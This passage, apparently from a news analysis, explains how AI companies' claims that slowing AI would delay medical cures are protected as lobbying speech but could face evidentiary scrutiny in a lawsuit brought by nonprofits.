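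Using a promised cure to argue for speed isn't illegal in itself. American law strongly protects opinions about public policy, including self-serving ones, and companies have a right to lobby against rules that would slow them down. If Zuckerberg tells Congress that limits on AI would delay a cure for cancer, his opponents can't sue him for saying so.

If a company used that argument to defend itself in court, it would have to support it with evidence. Before ordering a company to stop something, judges usually weigh the harm the order would prevent against the harm it would cause. Some California courts also weigh a practice's usefulness against its harm when deciding whether it is unfair. In the nonprofits' case, the companies could say that freezing AI would lead to patients' deaths. The nonprofits could then demand documents and question witnesses under oath about which cures the companies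 expect, when they expect them, and whether those cures require a more capable model. The nonprofits could also quote Amodei, who wrote in September that building AI too fast is reckless.
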